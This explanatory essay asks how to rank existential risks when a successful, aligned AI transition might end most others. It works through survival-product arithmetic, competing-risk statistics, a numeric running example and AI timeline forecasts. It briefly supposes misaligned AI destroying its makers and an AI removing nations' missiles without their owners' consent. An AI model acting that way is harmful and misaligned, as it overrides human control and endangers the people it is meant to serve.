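# Prioritizing existential risks when solving one would also solve others

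## Existential risks and the idea that aligned AI would remove most of them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that would destroy humanity's potential just as permanently. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence that its makers cannot control. Nobody has enough money or labour to work on all of these as much as they deserve, so people rank them, and most rankings consider each risk separately. But the risks interact, and if people build very capable AI that does what they intend, it might remove most of the other dangers. This possibility affects how much anyone should spend on those dangers now.

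### What the terms mean

The word "permanently" is important in the definition because it excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) with Derek Parfit's comparison of a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everybody. Parfit believed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he saw a bigger difference between the two wars, because only the war that kills everybody would eliminate humanity's future.

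Bostrom's definition also covers outcomes in which nobody dies. Humanity might stagnate permanently, or it might reach advanced technology under bad arrangements that no one can ever repair. AI could cause the second outcome. In 2013 Bostrom reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical, and warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgment. He expected most of the risk to come from human activity, since humanity has already survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years.

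Aligned AI is AI that reliably does what its developers or humanity intend. Similarly, an office assistant told to "clear my desk" does what was intended by filing the papers rather than throwing them away. Developers and humanity may want different things, so an AI can be aligned with one person, such as a dictator it obeys perfectly, without being aligned with humanity.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, gives the example of a person who never ages and has the same death rate at 100 as at 15. This person is not immortal, because they will eventually have a fatal accident. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If the person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year,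 their chance of surviving a thousand years is about 61%, and their chance of surviving a million is practically zero.

A state risk builds up for as long as a person, or humanity, stays in a vulnerable condition. For a patient with a weak blood vessel in the brain, each year of waiting brings another chance that the vessel bursts. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, is the risk of passing from one condition to another. Surgery on the vessel carries this kind of risk, which the patient runs once. If the surgery goes well, it also ends the risk of waiting.

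*State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, uses asteroids and AI as its main examples. Asteroids are a state risk. One is likelier to hit by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could, so there is some reason to reduce state risks early. With AI, the danger starts when the transition starts, and there is no general presumption for or against delaying the transition. The entry also argues that, because most existential risk comes from human activity, most of it is transition risk. This seems too quick, since people built the nuclear arsenals, yet the danger from them accumulates every year they stand ready.

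### Where the idea came from

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), had already recommended speeding up technologies, such as superintelligence, that reduce the dangers of other technologies. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom's main worry there was molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things to atomic precision. Somebody might use it to make tiny machines that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere, and these could be much easier to build than a defence against them. A superintelligence could advise on policy. It could also speed up the whole field of nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first of these machines and an adequate defence. The world would then be exposed to the danger for fewer years, even if no single year were safer.

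A year later, Bostrom made a broader claim in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He expected a superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology that people could already foresee, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely and ways to eliminate disease. It would also be better than people at working out which policies lead to which results. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could help humanity "reduce or eliminate other existential risks", such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. For this reason, he wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

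Bostrom mostly left open how the AI would do all this. The weaponry on the list suggests that it could prevent nuclear war by removing the missiles, though their owners might not agree to that. The phrase "reduce or eliminate" is also broad enough to include both an AI that cut the risk of nanotechnological war by a tenth and one that removed it entirely.

Bostrom's 2003 claim also assumes a superintelligence whose top goal is friendliness, and he thought at least all humans should have a significant share in its goodwill. A superintelligence that served only its creators, or whoever had commissioned it, would count as a failure. The AI in his argument is therefore aligned with humanity at large, and the same benefits would not necessarily come from an AI that merely obeys the company or government that built it.

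Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press) starts its argument from hazard rates. Humanity has survived so far partly because, for nearly all of its past, there were no hydrogen bombs and no laboratories that could produce superviruses. Now that these exist, humanity is like a person who does not age, and could last another million years only by reducing every such risk to nearly zero. Yudkowsky did not believe that human institutions could do this. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for decades, but with close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a fairly good record is not enough over a million years. Yudkowsky therefore saw smarter-than-human minds as the way to "close the window of vulnerability", but in the same sentence called the challenge of creating them probably the single most dangerous risk of all.

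Yudkowsky calls the desirable kind of AI "Friendly AI". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes it as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the AI improves itself. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky writes that a Friendly AI with molecular nanotechnology could presumably solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or by creative thinking. He warns readers against picturing this too modestly. People imagine a cure for cancer, when the AI might instead make biological cells programmable and so deal with cancer, diabetes and obesity together. He expects success with Friendly AI to help with nearly any other problem, specifically including the dangers of nanotechnology. The 2010 paper adds that AI smarter than humans could help "avert long-term nuclear risks", but doesn't explain how.

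Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter recommended assuming that the AI can do practically anything, because a designer who assumes this will notice when a design is unsafe. This assumption is cautious for judging the harm AI might do, but generous for judging how much it would help against pandemics or nuclear war, since a real AI may fall short of it. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky gave a figure for how much of the other risks would remain after aligned AI was achieved, and anyone setting priorities needs that figure, or at least a range.

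### How people usually rank problems

The standard method multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 while working on GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses that version under slightly different names (scale, solvability, neglectedness). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* contains these definitions:

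- **Importance**: the good done by solving the problem, or a given share of it.
- **Tractability**: the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. The usual test is a doubling.
- **Neglectedness**: the proportional increase in resources that one extra dollar or person represents. It is large when few people work on the problem.

Multiplied together, the units cancel:

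(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose that 100 people work on a problem, that solving it completely would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that doubling the effort would solve 1% of it. Then another 100 people would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 0.0001 each. In practice, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where a two-point increase means a tenfold increase in the factor, and then adds the scores.

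The "one percentage point" can be misleading because it comes from comparing a world where the problem is solved with one where it isn't, while keeping everything else the same. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* makes this assumption explicit when it says that a problem ten times bigger gives an extra worker ten times the impact "holding everything else equal". But suppose aligned AI will end pandemics ten years from now. Solving pandemics today then gives ten years of protection rather than a whole future of it, so the percentage point is too high. The formula has no term for what happens to AI, so the score doesn't change unless someone re-estimates the importance of pandemics.

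In its framework, 80,000 Hours says that importance should "ideally" include the benefits that progress on one problem has for others, and in its newer guide it tells readers to ask whether progress on one problem would unlock progress elsewhere. This raises the score of a problem whose solution would help solve others, but it doesn't lower the scores of those other problems. For example, a world might have just two risks, A and B, of one percentage point each, where solving A would also eliminate B. With the spillover included, A is worth two points and B is still worth one, so the scores add up to three points of benefit in a world with two points of risk. To correct this, one would have to lower B's score according to how likely somebody is to solve A anyway, and how soon. That requires modeling A and B together, because even careful scoring of each one separately would miss how they interact.

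### How the risks interact

Three interactions between risks matter for priorities. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind the one where **one success removes other risks**. AI is the extreme case, but in a 2002 paper Bostrom also named intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance as technologies that could reduce a wide range of dangers. He warned that dictators can use surveillance too.

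The order in which catastrophes would happen also matters. If an engineered pandemic kills everyone in five years, work on aligning the AI of ten years from now will have saved nobody. The same is true of work on later dangers if an AI catastrophe kills everyone first.

**Work on one risk can also raise or lower another**, even if the work doesn't fully succeed and no catastrophe occurs. Yudkowsky gave the example of computing power, which makes AI easier to build but does nothing to make it friendly. A project that needed much faster computers for some good purpose could therefore add to the risk from AI. Progress in AI can also increase other risks directly. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, which puts the risks from advanced AI at the top, warns that AI models could help a non-specialist build a biological weapon, and that a country might attack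 if it saw a rival about to pull far ahead in AI. The same guide predicts that the wealth from advanced AI would make many problems far easier to solve, with cheaper green energy and new treatments for disease. Whether AI work raises or lowers other risks can therefore depend on the kind of work and when its effects arrive.

### A running example

A small model makes these interactions easier to follow. Its numbers are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

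- Background risk, meaning all existential risk other than the risk that the AI transition fails, is 0.3% a year.
- The AI transition comes at the end of year 10. This is the arrival of AI capable enough to decide humanity's future, and the model treats it as a single event that either succeeds or fails.
- The transition fails with probability 20%, and failure is an existential catastrophe.
- The horizon is 100 years, so ten years lie before the transition and ninety after it.

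Background risk here is a state risk with a constant hazard rate. It includes asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and every other risk apart from the AI transition. The 20% is a transition risk, which humanity faces only if it survives the first ten years. Reality is much less simple, since nobody knows the date of the transition and AI may well arrive in stages.

The one quantity not yet set is residual risk, the share of background risk that remains after a successful AI transition. If residual risk is zero, success reduces the hazard rate to zero for the other ninety years, which is the strongest version of the claim about aligned AI. If it is 100%, humanity still faces the same 0.3% risk a year after a successful transition as it did before.

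## How one success changes the value of reducing every other risk

Humanity has to survive every existential risk it faces, because a single catastrophe is enough to end its future. If the risks are independent, so that one catastrophe's happening or not has no effect on the chance of any other, the chance *S* of surviving them all is the product of the separate chances:

*S* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

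Suppose there are only two risks, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the chances of surviving risk 1 and risk 2. If a project raises *s*₁ by a small amount *x*, overall survival goes from *s*₁*s*₂ to (*s*₁ + *x*)*s*₂, a gain of *x* × *s*₂. A project that raises *s*₂ by the same amount gains *x* × *s*₁. The value of working on either risk therefore depends on the chance of surviving the other. For example, if a vaccine programme raises the chance of surviving pandemics by one percentage point, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving AI, the programme adds half a percentage point to overall survival. If somebody then makes AI completely safe without changing anything else, the programme adds a full point.

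So success against one independent risk makes work on all the others more valuable. This depends on the catastrophes being existential. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) found the opposite for disasters that people survive. In their simplest example, two disasters will certainly happen at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. A society facing both would give up as much as 40% of its consumption, now and at that date, to avert one of them, compared with 33% if it faced only one. The second disaster makes averting the first more valuable because it leaves people poorer, and poorer people suffer more from losing half of what they have left. This effect doesn't apply to existential catastrophes because they leave no survivors to become poorer.

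Under the product formula, each percentage point added to a survival chance also helps most for the risks that humanity is least likely to survive. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% doubles overall survival to 3.2%, but raising the 4% to just 9% multiplies it by 2.25, to 3.6%. When the researchers asked volunteers to divide a budget among such risks, the volunteers gave too little to the ones with the worst odds.

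Jonas Moss argues in a forum post, *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, that the same formula can change which career does the most good. Moss's example has a 90% risk from AI, a 10% risk from pandemics and a 1% risk from asteroids. The product formula gives a total risk of about 91%, whereas adding the three would give an impossible 101%. Moss ranks careers by taking the amount a person could reduce each risk and dividing it by the chance of surviving that risk. To do as much good working on asteroids as on AI, a person would have to be able to reduce asteroid risk 9.9 times as much as AI risk, since 0.99 ÷ 0.1 = 9.9. For pandemics the figure is 9.

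### When adding the risks is accurate enough

Those examples use very large risks. Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton and one of the paper's authors, presented its results on the EA Forum using an example with three disasters, whose probabilities were 98%, 91% and 57%. Vasco Grilo, a commenter, pointed out that this leaves a 0.08% chance of survival. Grilo thinks the chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%, and that when it is that high, people can add up the reductions in each risk. If returns didn't diminish, they should then put all their money where it removes the most risk per dollar.

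Grilo supported this with some algebra. If two risks have probabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, and projects cut them by *d*₁ and *d*₂, overall survival rises by

(1 − *r*₂)*d*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*d*₂ + *d*₁*d*₂

The two brackets are close to 1 when both risks are at most 10%, and the last term is tiny when the projects are small. When both conditions hold, the expression is roughly *d*₁ + *d*₂.

Elga largely agreed, and calculated how much the ranking could change. If humanity's chances of surviving two risks are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the same small improvement is worth *s*₂/*s*₁ times as much on risk 1 as on risk 2. With a 90% chance of surviving risk 1 and a 99% chance of surviving risk 2, the improvement is worth 10% more on risk 1. If the chance of surviving risk 1 is 80% instead, it is worth about 24% more. Elga called the difference modest for risks with survival chances above 90%, and noted that Toby Ord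 had made a similar point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. Ord's point was that the effect hardly matters when all the risks are close to zero.

A difference of 10% or even 24% will rarely change which risk to prioritize, since nobody can estimate the tractability of these problems that precisely. It matters even less when the risks differ greatly in size. *A critique of The Precipice*, a forum essay, compares a one-in-six risk from AI with a one-in-100,000 risk from asteroids and concludes that eliminating the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable. The product formula gives about 20,000 times, a difference that wouldn't change a sensible person's plans.

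Grilo's shortcut has two limits, though. First, when there are many risks, it can greatly overstate how much good a project does, even if it ranks projects correctly. Suppose humanity faces ten independent risks of 10% each. Cutting one of them by a percentage point raises the chance of overall survival by only 0.39 points, because humanity still has to survive the other nine. The error is the same for all ten, so their ranking doesn't change. Second, small annual risks accumulate. A background risk of 0.3% a year comes to 3% over ten years, well within Grilo's 10% threshold, but 26% over a hundred. People who care about the long run therefore can't assume that every risk is below 10%.

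### Risks that tend to strike together, or apart

Real risks may not be independent. Two risks are correlated if the catastrophes would tend to happen in the same futures, and anti-correlated if they would tend to happen in different ones. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, Ord argues in his book that when risks are highly correlated, the larger ones account for a disproportionate share of the total risk.

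A made-up pair of risks, one of 10% and one of 30%, shows why:

| How the risks are related | Total risk | Gain from removing the 10% risk | Gain from removing the 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated as strongly as possible | 30% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Independent | 37% | 7 points | 27 points |
| Never in the same future | 40% | 10 points | 30 points |

In the top row, the smaller catastrophe would happen only in futures that the larger one would ruin anyway, so removing the smaller one alone does not raise the chance of survival. In the bottom row, no future contains both catastrophes, so reducing either risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. The total risk is then the sum of the two, however large they are.

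It isn't obvious which row is closest to reality. A commenter on Moss's post doubted that the risks were independent, because some uncertainties affect many of them at once, such as whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. Moss replied that the uncertainties would often be independent, and that uncertainty about AI doom probably has little to do with uncertainty about pandemics. This seems optimistic, because if AI models can help a non-specialist build a biological weapon, as 80,000 Hours warns, then a world that handles AI carelessly is likely to face more danger from pandemics too. Risks could also be anti-correlated. For example, worldwide surveillance might make engineered pandemics less likely but permanent dictatorship more likely.

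Correlation between risks can change the value of work on one of them, but it can't represent aligned AI removing the others. Representing that requires a hazard rate that changes after the transition.

### The running example with and without the interaction

In the first version, a successful AI transition has no effect on background risk, so humanity has to survive both the transition and a hundred years of background risk at 0.3% a year.

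- The chance of surviving background risk is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74.0%.
- The chance that the transition succeeds is 80%.
- Overall survival is 0.740 × 0.8 = 59.2%.
- Removing all background risk raises this to 80%, a gain of 20.8 points.
- Removing all AI risk raises it to 74.0%, a gain of 14.8 points.

Background risk looks like the better target. But if a successful transition ends it completely, humanity has to survive it for only the first ten years.

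- The chance of surviving those ten years is 0.997¹⁰, or 97.0%.
- The chance that the transition succeeds is still 80%, and after it succeeds nothing else can go wrong.
- Overall survival is 0.970 × 0.8 = 77.6%.
- Removing all background risk raises this to 80%, a gain of 2.4 points.
- Removing all AI risk raises it to 97.0%, a gain of 19.4 points.

The ranking has flipped, and by a wide margin:

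| What people achieve | Gain if AI success leaves background risk unchanged | Gain if AI success ends background risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all background risk | 20.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Remove all AI risk | 14.8 points | 19.4 points |
| Remove both | 40.8 points | 22.4 points |

When people can remove one of two independent risks entirely, they gain more by removing the larger one. Without the interaction, background risk is 26% and AI risk, the chance of a failed transition, is 20%, so removing background risk is worth more. With the interaction, background risk lasts only ten years and amounts to 3%, while AI risk is still 20%. The two would be equally worth removing if AI risk were also about 3%.

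The ranking also flips for smaller, more realistic reductions. Suppose people can cut either the yearly background risk or the chance of a failed AI transition by a tenth. Without the interaction, cutting background risk gains 1.8 points and cutting AI risk gains 1.5. With the interaction, those gains are 0.2 and 1.9 points. If AI success ended only part of the background risk, the gains would fall between the two cases.

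The table also shows that the interaction takes 18.4 points away from background work but adds only 4.6 to AI work, a quarter of what background work loses.

### Who gets the credit for an averted pandemic

We can see where the missing points went by imagining 1,000 possible versions of the next hundred years. Without AI, 30 of them would have a background catastrophe in the first ten years, 230 would have one in the following ninety, and 740 would have none. We then add an AI transition that fails in a fifth of each group and ends background risk in the rest.

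A late background catastrophe, such as a pandemic in year 40, would strike in 230 of the futures. In 184 of them, the transition succeeds and AI prevents the catastrophe. In the other 46, the transition fails, and humanity's future is lost before the catastrophe would have struck. Removing background risk would therefore save none of the 230, while making the transition certain to succeed would save the 46. Those 46 account for the 4.6 points that AI work gains from the interaction.

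The 184 futures are the 18.4 points that background work loses. We can't credit them to extra AI work either, because the transition was going to succeed in those futures anyway. A donation to AI safety only increases the chance that the transition succeeds. Lowering the chance of failure from 20% to 19% saves about 10 futures in 1,000, and only about 2 of those would otherwise have faced a late background catastrophe.

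The remaining futures complete the account:

- In 148 of the 740 futures without a background catastrophe, the transition fails. AI work alone would save them, which brings its total to 194.
- In 24 of the 30 futures with an early catastrophe, the transition would have succeeded if humanity had reached it. Background work alone would save them.
- In the other 6, humanity faces an early catastrophe and would then face a failed transition. Saving these takes both kinds of work.

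Together these make 224 futures, or the 22.4 points in the table.

Double counting happens when two programmes each take full credit for averting the same catastrophe. A pandemic programme that ignores AI would count the pandemic in year 40 as one it prevents, and an AI programme would count it too. If one programme claims the 20.8 points in the first column and the other claims the 19.4 in the second, their claims add up to 40.2 points of extra survival when only 22.4 are available.

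Economists face a similar problem with policies that help against several disasters at once. Martin and Pindyck consider a policy against nuclear terrorism that might also help prevent bioterrorism. They suggest treating the two as one type of catastrophe that the policy can avert at a single cost, so that the calculation includes the benefit only once. Even when disasters are unrelated, they find that the benefits of averting each one separately can't be added up. In their example, society would give up 40% of consumption to avert either of two disasters but only 60% to avert both. If averting each disaster costs 35%, both projects pass a separate cost-benefit test, yet society does best by paying for just one, because averting the other is then worth only 33% of what remains.

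Bundling avoids crediting both pandemic work and AI work with averting the pandemic of year 40, but the two do share some credit. In 6 futures, humanity needs both kinds of work to survive, so each programme can correctly be credited with saving all 6. If both programmes succeeded completely, the AI programme would be credited with 200 futures and the pandemic programme with 30. That adds up to 230, although together they would save only 224, because the 6 shared futures are counted twice.

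A funder can estimate how much its own money would change, given what everyone else is likely to do, without settling how to divide the credit for those 6. In the model, pandemic work saves close to 30 futures if other people are very likely to solve the AI problem, and 24 if they are likely to do nothing more about it. In both cases, the pandemic would have come before the AI transition in every future saved.

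## What changes when another catastrophe comes before the AI transition

If a successful AI transition ends all other risks, the value of work on pandemics or nuclear war depends on the chance that such a catastrophe comes first. Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem in medicine, where a patient may have both cancer and heart disease, and death from one rules out death from the other.

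### The chance that a cause strikes first

Statisticians call causes of death like these competing risks. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, described them by giving each laboratory animal one potential survival time per cause, meaning the age at which it would die if that cause were the only one. The animal's actual age at death is the shortest of these times. Each cause then has two different probabilities:

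- The **crude** probability is the chance that the animal dies of that cause by a given age while all the other causes are present. In other words, it is the chance that this cause strikes first.
- The **net** probability is the chance that the animal would die of that cause by that age if no other cause existed.

Each cause also has its own hazard rate. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes a patient who can leave an initial state in two ways, and it treats the two hazards as momentary forces that pull the patient towards one exit or the other.

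The competing event doesn't have to be a death. A patient who goes home cured can no longer die of an infection from the hospital ward. The AI transition competes with background risk in both ways, since failure ends humanity's future before a later pandemic can, and success prevents the pandemic. If success ends background risk completely, the running example gives these figures:

| Catastrophe within 100 years | Net probability | Crude probability |
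|---|---|---|
| Background catastrophe | 26.0% | 3.0% |
| Failed AI transition | 20.0% | 19.4% |

The crude probabilities add up to the total risk of 22.4%, but the net ones don't.

The example fixes the transition in year 10, but the method also works when the date is unknown. Suppose that each year the transition has a chance *a* of arriving and a background catastrophe has a chance *b* of happening. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is roughly *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 10% (an average wait of ten years) and *b* is 0.3%, that chance is 2.9%, almost the same as with a fixed date.

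### Why data can't settle whether the causes are independent

These figures assume that background risk and AI risk are independent. For causes of death, Tsiatis proved that records of the time and cause of each death can't test this assumption. If an animal dies of one disease at age 4, the experimenter learns that the other disease would have killed it later, but not how much later. Many different relationships between the diseases could therefore produce the same records. Some model with independent causes always fits the records exactly, so a good fit doesn't confirm that the causes are independent.

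Tsiatis gave an example to show how large the resulting error can be. The chance that an animal's potential survival times exceed *t*₁ for the first cause and *t*₂ for the second is

exp(−*λt*₁ − *μt*₂ − *δt*₁*t*₂)

where *λ* and *μ* set the strength of each cause and *δ* sets how strongly they are connected. If only the first cause existed, the animal's chance of reaching age *t* would be exp(−*λt*). A researcher who wrongly assumed independence would calculate exp(−*λt* − *δt*²/2) instead, even with perfect data. With *λ* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.02, the true chance of reaching age 10 is 37%, and the researcher's answer is 14%.

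More information about each individual can sometimes solve the problem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which explanatory variables overturn Tsiatis's result for two common types of model. That requires data on many individuals who differ in known ways, but there is only one humanity, and it hasn't gone extinct. People who study existential risk therefore lack even the crude probabilities that Tsiatis took as known. They have to judge how the risks depend on each other by reasoning about mechanisms, such as how a war would affect the laboratories that build AI. Tsiatis gave similar advice for medicine, where a realistic analysis of competing risks would need a closer study of the biology.

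### Why removing one cause can gain so little

Even when causes are independent, removing one may achieve less than its death toll suggests. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?*, reported that cancer caused nearly 18% of deaths in the United States, about 350,000 a year. Yet eradicating it would have added only 2.3 years, or 3%, to the life expectancy of American men at 1964 death rates. Most people saved from cancer would have been old enough to die of something else fairly soon, as cancer struck on average only about ten years earlier than heart disease.

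The gain from removing a cause of death depends on how much longer the people it would have killed then live. Eliminating tuberculosis lengthened life appreciably because many of its victims were young. Keyfitz also calculated that cutting death rates by 1% at every age would lengthen life by 1% if the rate were the same at all ages, but by almost nothing if everybody lived to exactly 75 and then died. For American men in 1964, the same cut would have lengthened life by about 0.2%.

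Humanity's hazard rate may not rise with age as a person's does. If a successful AI transition ends the other risks, a civilisation saved from a pandemic in year 5 only has to get through the AI transition in year 10 to have a long future. Preventing that pandemic is like saving a child from tuberculosis, since the child will probably live for decades. But if AI leaves the other risks in place and people keep inventing new weapons, preventing one catastrophe may be more like curing cancer in an 85-year-old, who is likely to die of something else soon afterwards.

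Keyfitz regarded the estimate for cancer as an upper limit, since people who get cancer are probably more prone to other diseases. Cancer and heart disease might even both result from the same ageing process, in which case medical research should aim at ageing. The equivalent for existential risk might be hostility between great powers, which could make nuclear war, biological weapons and careless AI development all more likely.

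### How much the arrival date matters

The later the transition comes, the more time a background catastrophe has to come first. This table keeps every other number in the running example the same, and again assumes that success ends background risk:

| Year of the transition | Background risk before it | Gain from removing all background risk | Gain from removing all AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.7 points | 19.8 points |
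| 10 | 3.0% | 2.4 points | 19.4 points |
| 30 | 8.6% | 6.9 points | 18.3 points |

If the AI transition comes in year 3, removing AI risk is worth about 28 times as much as removing background risk. If it comes in year 30, removing AI risk is worth less than three times as much, and if it comes after about 74 years, the two are worth the same.

Short timelines therefore weaken the case for working on other risks, but they don't eliminate it. Raising humanity's chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points is still a large benefit. Removing background risk for three years would be the better investment if it cost less than 1/28 as much as removing AI risk.

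Some forecasters now expect very capable AI even sooner than year 3. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its latest estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress down substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone closer to the AI transition in the running example.

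Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

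The group's view of AI progress has changed repeatedly this year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The timelines in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were only slightly shorter, and even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that its members inferred in November. These are serious forecasts, and they have consistently moved earlier since April, but an estimate that can change this much in three months is a poor reason to shut down pandemic research.

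The November forecast also gives substantial probability to later dates. Suppose the transition is equally likely to come at the end of year 1 or in year 10. Background risk before the transition then averages 1.6%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the futures where the transition is late. So people who work on pandemics or nuclear war should mostly plan for the late futures, even if they think the early ones are just as likely.

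### Which technology should come first

So far, background risk has been a state risk. Developing a new weapon or technology is a transition risk, and for transition risks, the order in which technologies arrive may matter more than when any one of them arrives.

Bostrom had wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology since at least 2003, and he argued for this order more fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected a superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It would also make accidents with new technologies less likely, since it would make fewer mistakes than people. If it led to a single decision-making authority for the whole world, which Bostrom called a singleton, it could end wars and technology races too.

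The argument is that superintelligence would reduce the risks from advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology wouldn't reduce the risks from superintelligence. Humanity would therefore have to survive both risks if nanotechnology came first, but only the risk from superintelligence if superintelligence came first.

Suppose that developing nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and developing superintelligence carries a 20% risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 10% + (90% × 20%), or 28%. Superintelligence should come first in this example even though it is more dangerous.

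The argument assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but Bostrom doubted this. Researchers would have longer to work out how to control a later superintelligence, which also matters for deciding when to attempt the transition. In a footnote, he considered whether nanotechnology would be good practice, since an easier challenge might force countries to cooperate and build better institutions before they faced superintelligence. But nanotechnology might also produce much faster computers, which would make AI easier to build.

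Which order is better depends mainly on how much safer superintelligence would become if it came second. In the example, putting nanotechnology first would be equally good if it cut the risk from superintelligence from 20% to about 11%. That is a big improvement to expect from practice on a different technology, but it may be reasonable to expect from several extra decades of work on controlling AI.

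The argument also gives only limited reason to hurry. As Bostrom pointed out, speeding up superintelligence protects humanity from nanotechnology only if it makes superintelligence arrive first. If nanotechnology is five years away and superintelligence is ten, getting superintelligence in eight years still leaves humanity facing both dangers, with two fewer years to prepare for superintelligence. If the AI Futures Project is right, superintelligence will probably come before advanced nanotechnology even if nobody speeds it up.

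Bostrom thought existing dangers were low enough that delaying AI by a decade would add very little risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a star and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. People call this step the Great Filter. If it lies in humanity's future, it probably isn't the kind of AI that Bostrom feared, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised space would be just as visible as they would have been. Dangers that come before AI would then be worse than they look.

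One member of the reading group replied that the known dangers aren't nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests that the hard step, possibly the origin of life, is in the past. Another member noted that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then colonising space. The Great Filter is a reason to take unknown dangers seriously, but it depends on disputed reasoning about humanity's place in the universe, and it doesn't show whether 0.3% a year is too low.

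### Catastrophes that people survive

A disaster that most people survive is much more likely than one that ends humanity's future, and it could still affect how the AI transition goes. *Compound existential risk*, a reference entry, defines the term as an existential risk that arises from two or more distinct events, none of which has to be existential by itself. It illustrates the idea with the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became too congested to keep taxiing planes separate from those taking off, and two planes collided on the runway.

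A war between great powers is an obvious candidate for the earlier catastrophe. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the forum writer poppinfresh (2022) estimated a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100, a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 0.1–1% chance of a war that kills everybody. Nearly all the wars in this forecast would therefore leave survivors, who would still have to get through the AI transition.

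A war between the United States and China could delay AI. It would disrupt the trade that supplies the AI industry with chips, and attacks on power grids could stop data centres from running. A severe pandemic could also slow the economy. Destruction on this scale would plausibly delay AI, but it is harder to say for how long. According to poppinfresh, countries have recovered from past wars surprisingly quickly, and the world wars are not noticeable on a graph of world population. The Cold War accelerated work on computers and rockets, so a conflict that left laboratories intact might bring the transition forward.

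A delay to the AI transition gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also prolongs their exposure to background risk. In the running example, moving the transition from year 10 to year 20 lowers the chance of survival by 2.3 percentage points if the risk of failure stays at 20%. Survivors of a war might have little time or money for AI safety, so the extra years could improve it less than ten years of peace would.

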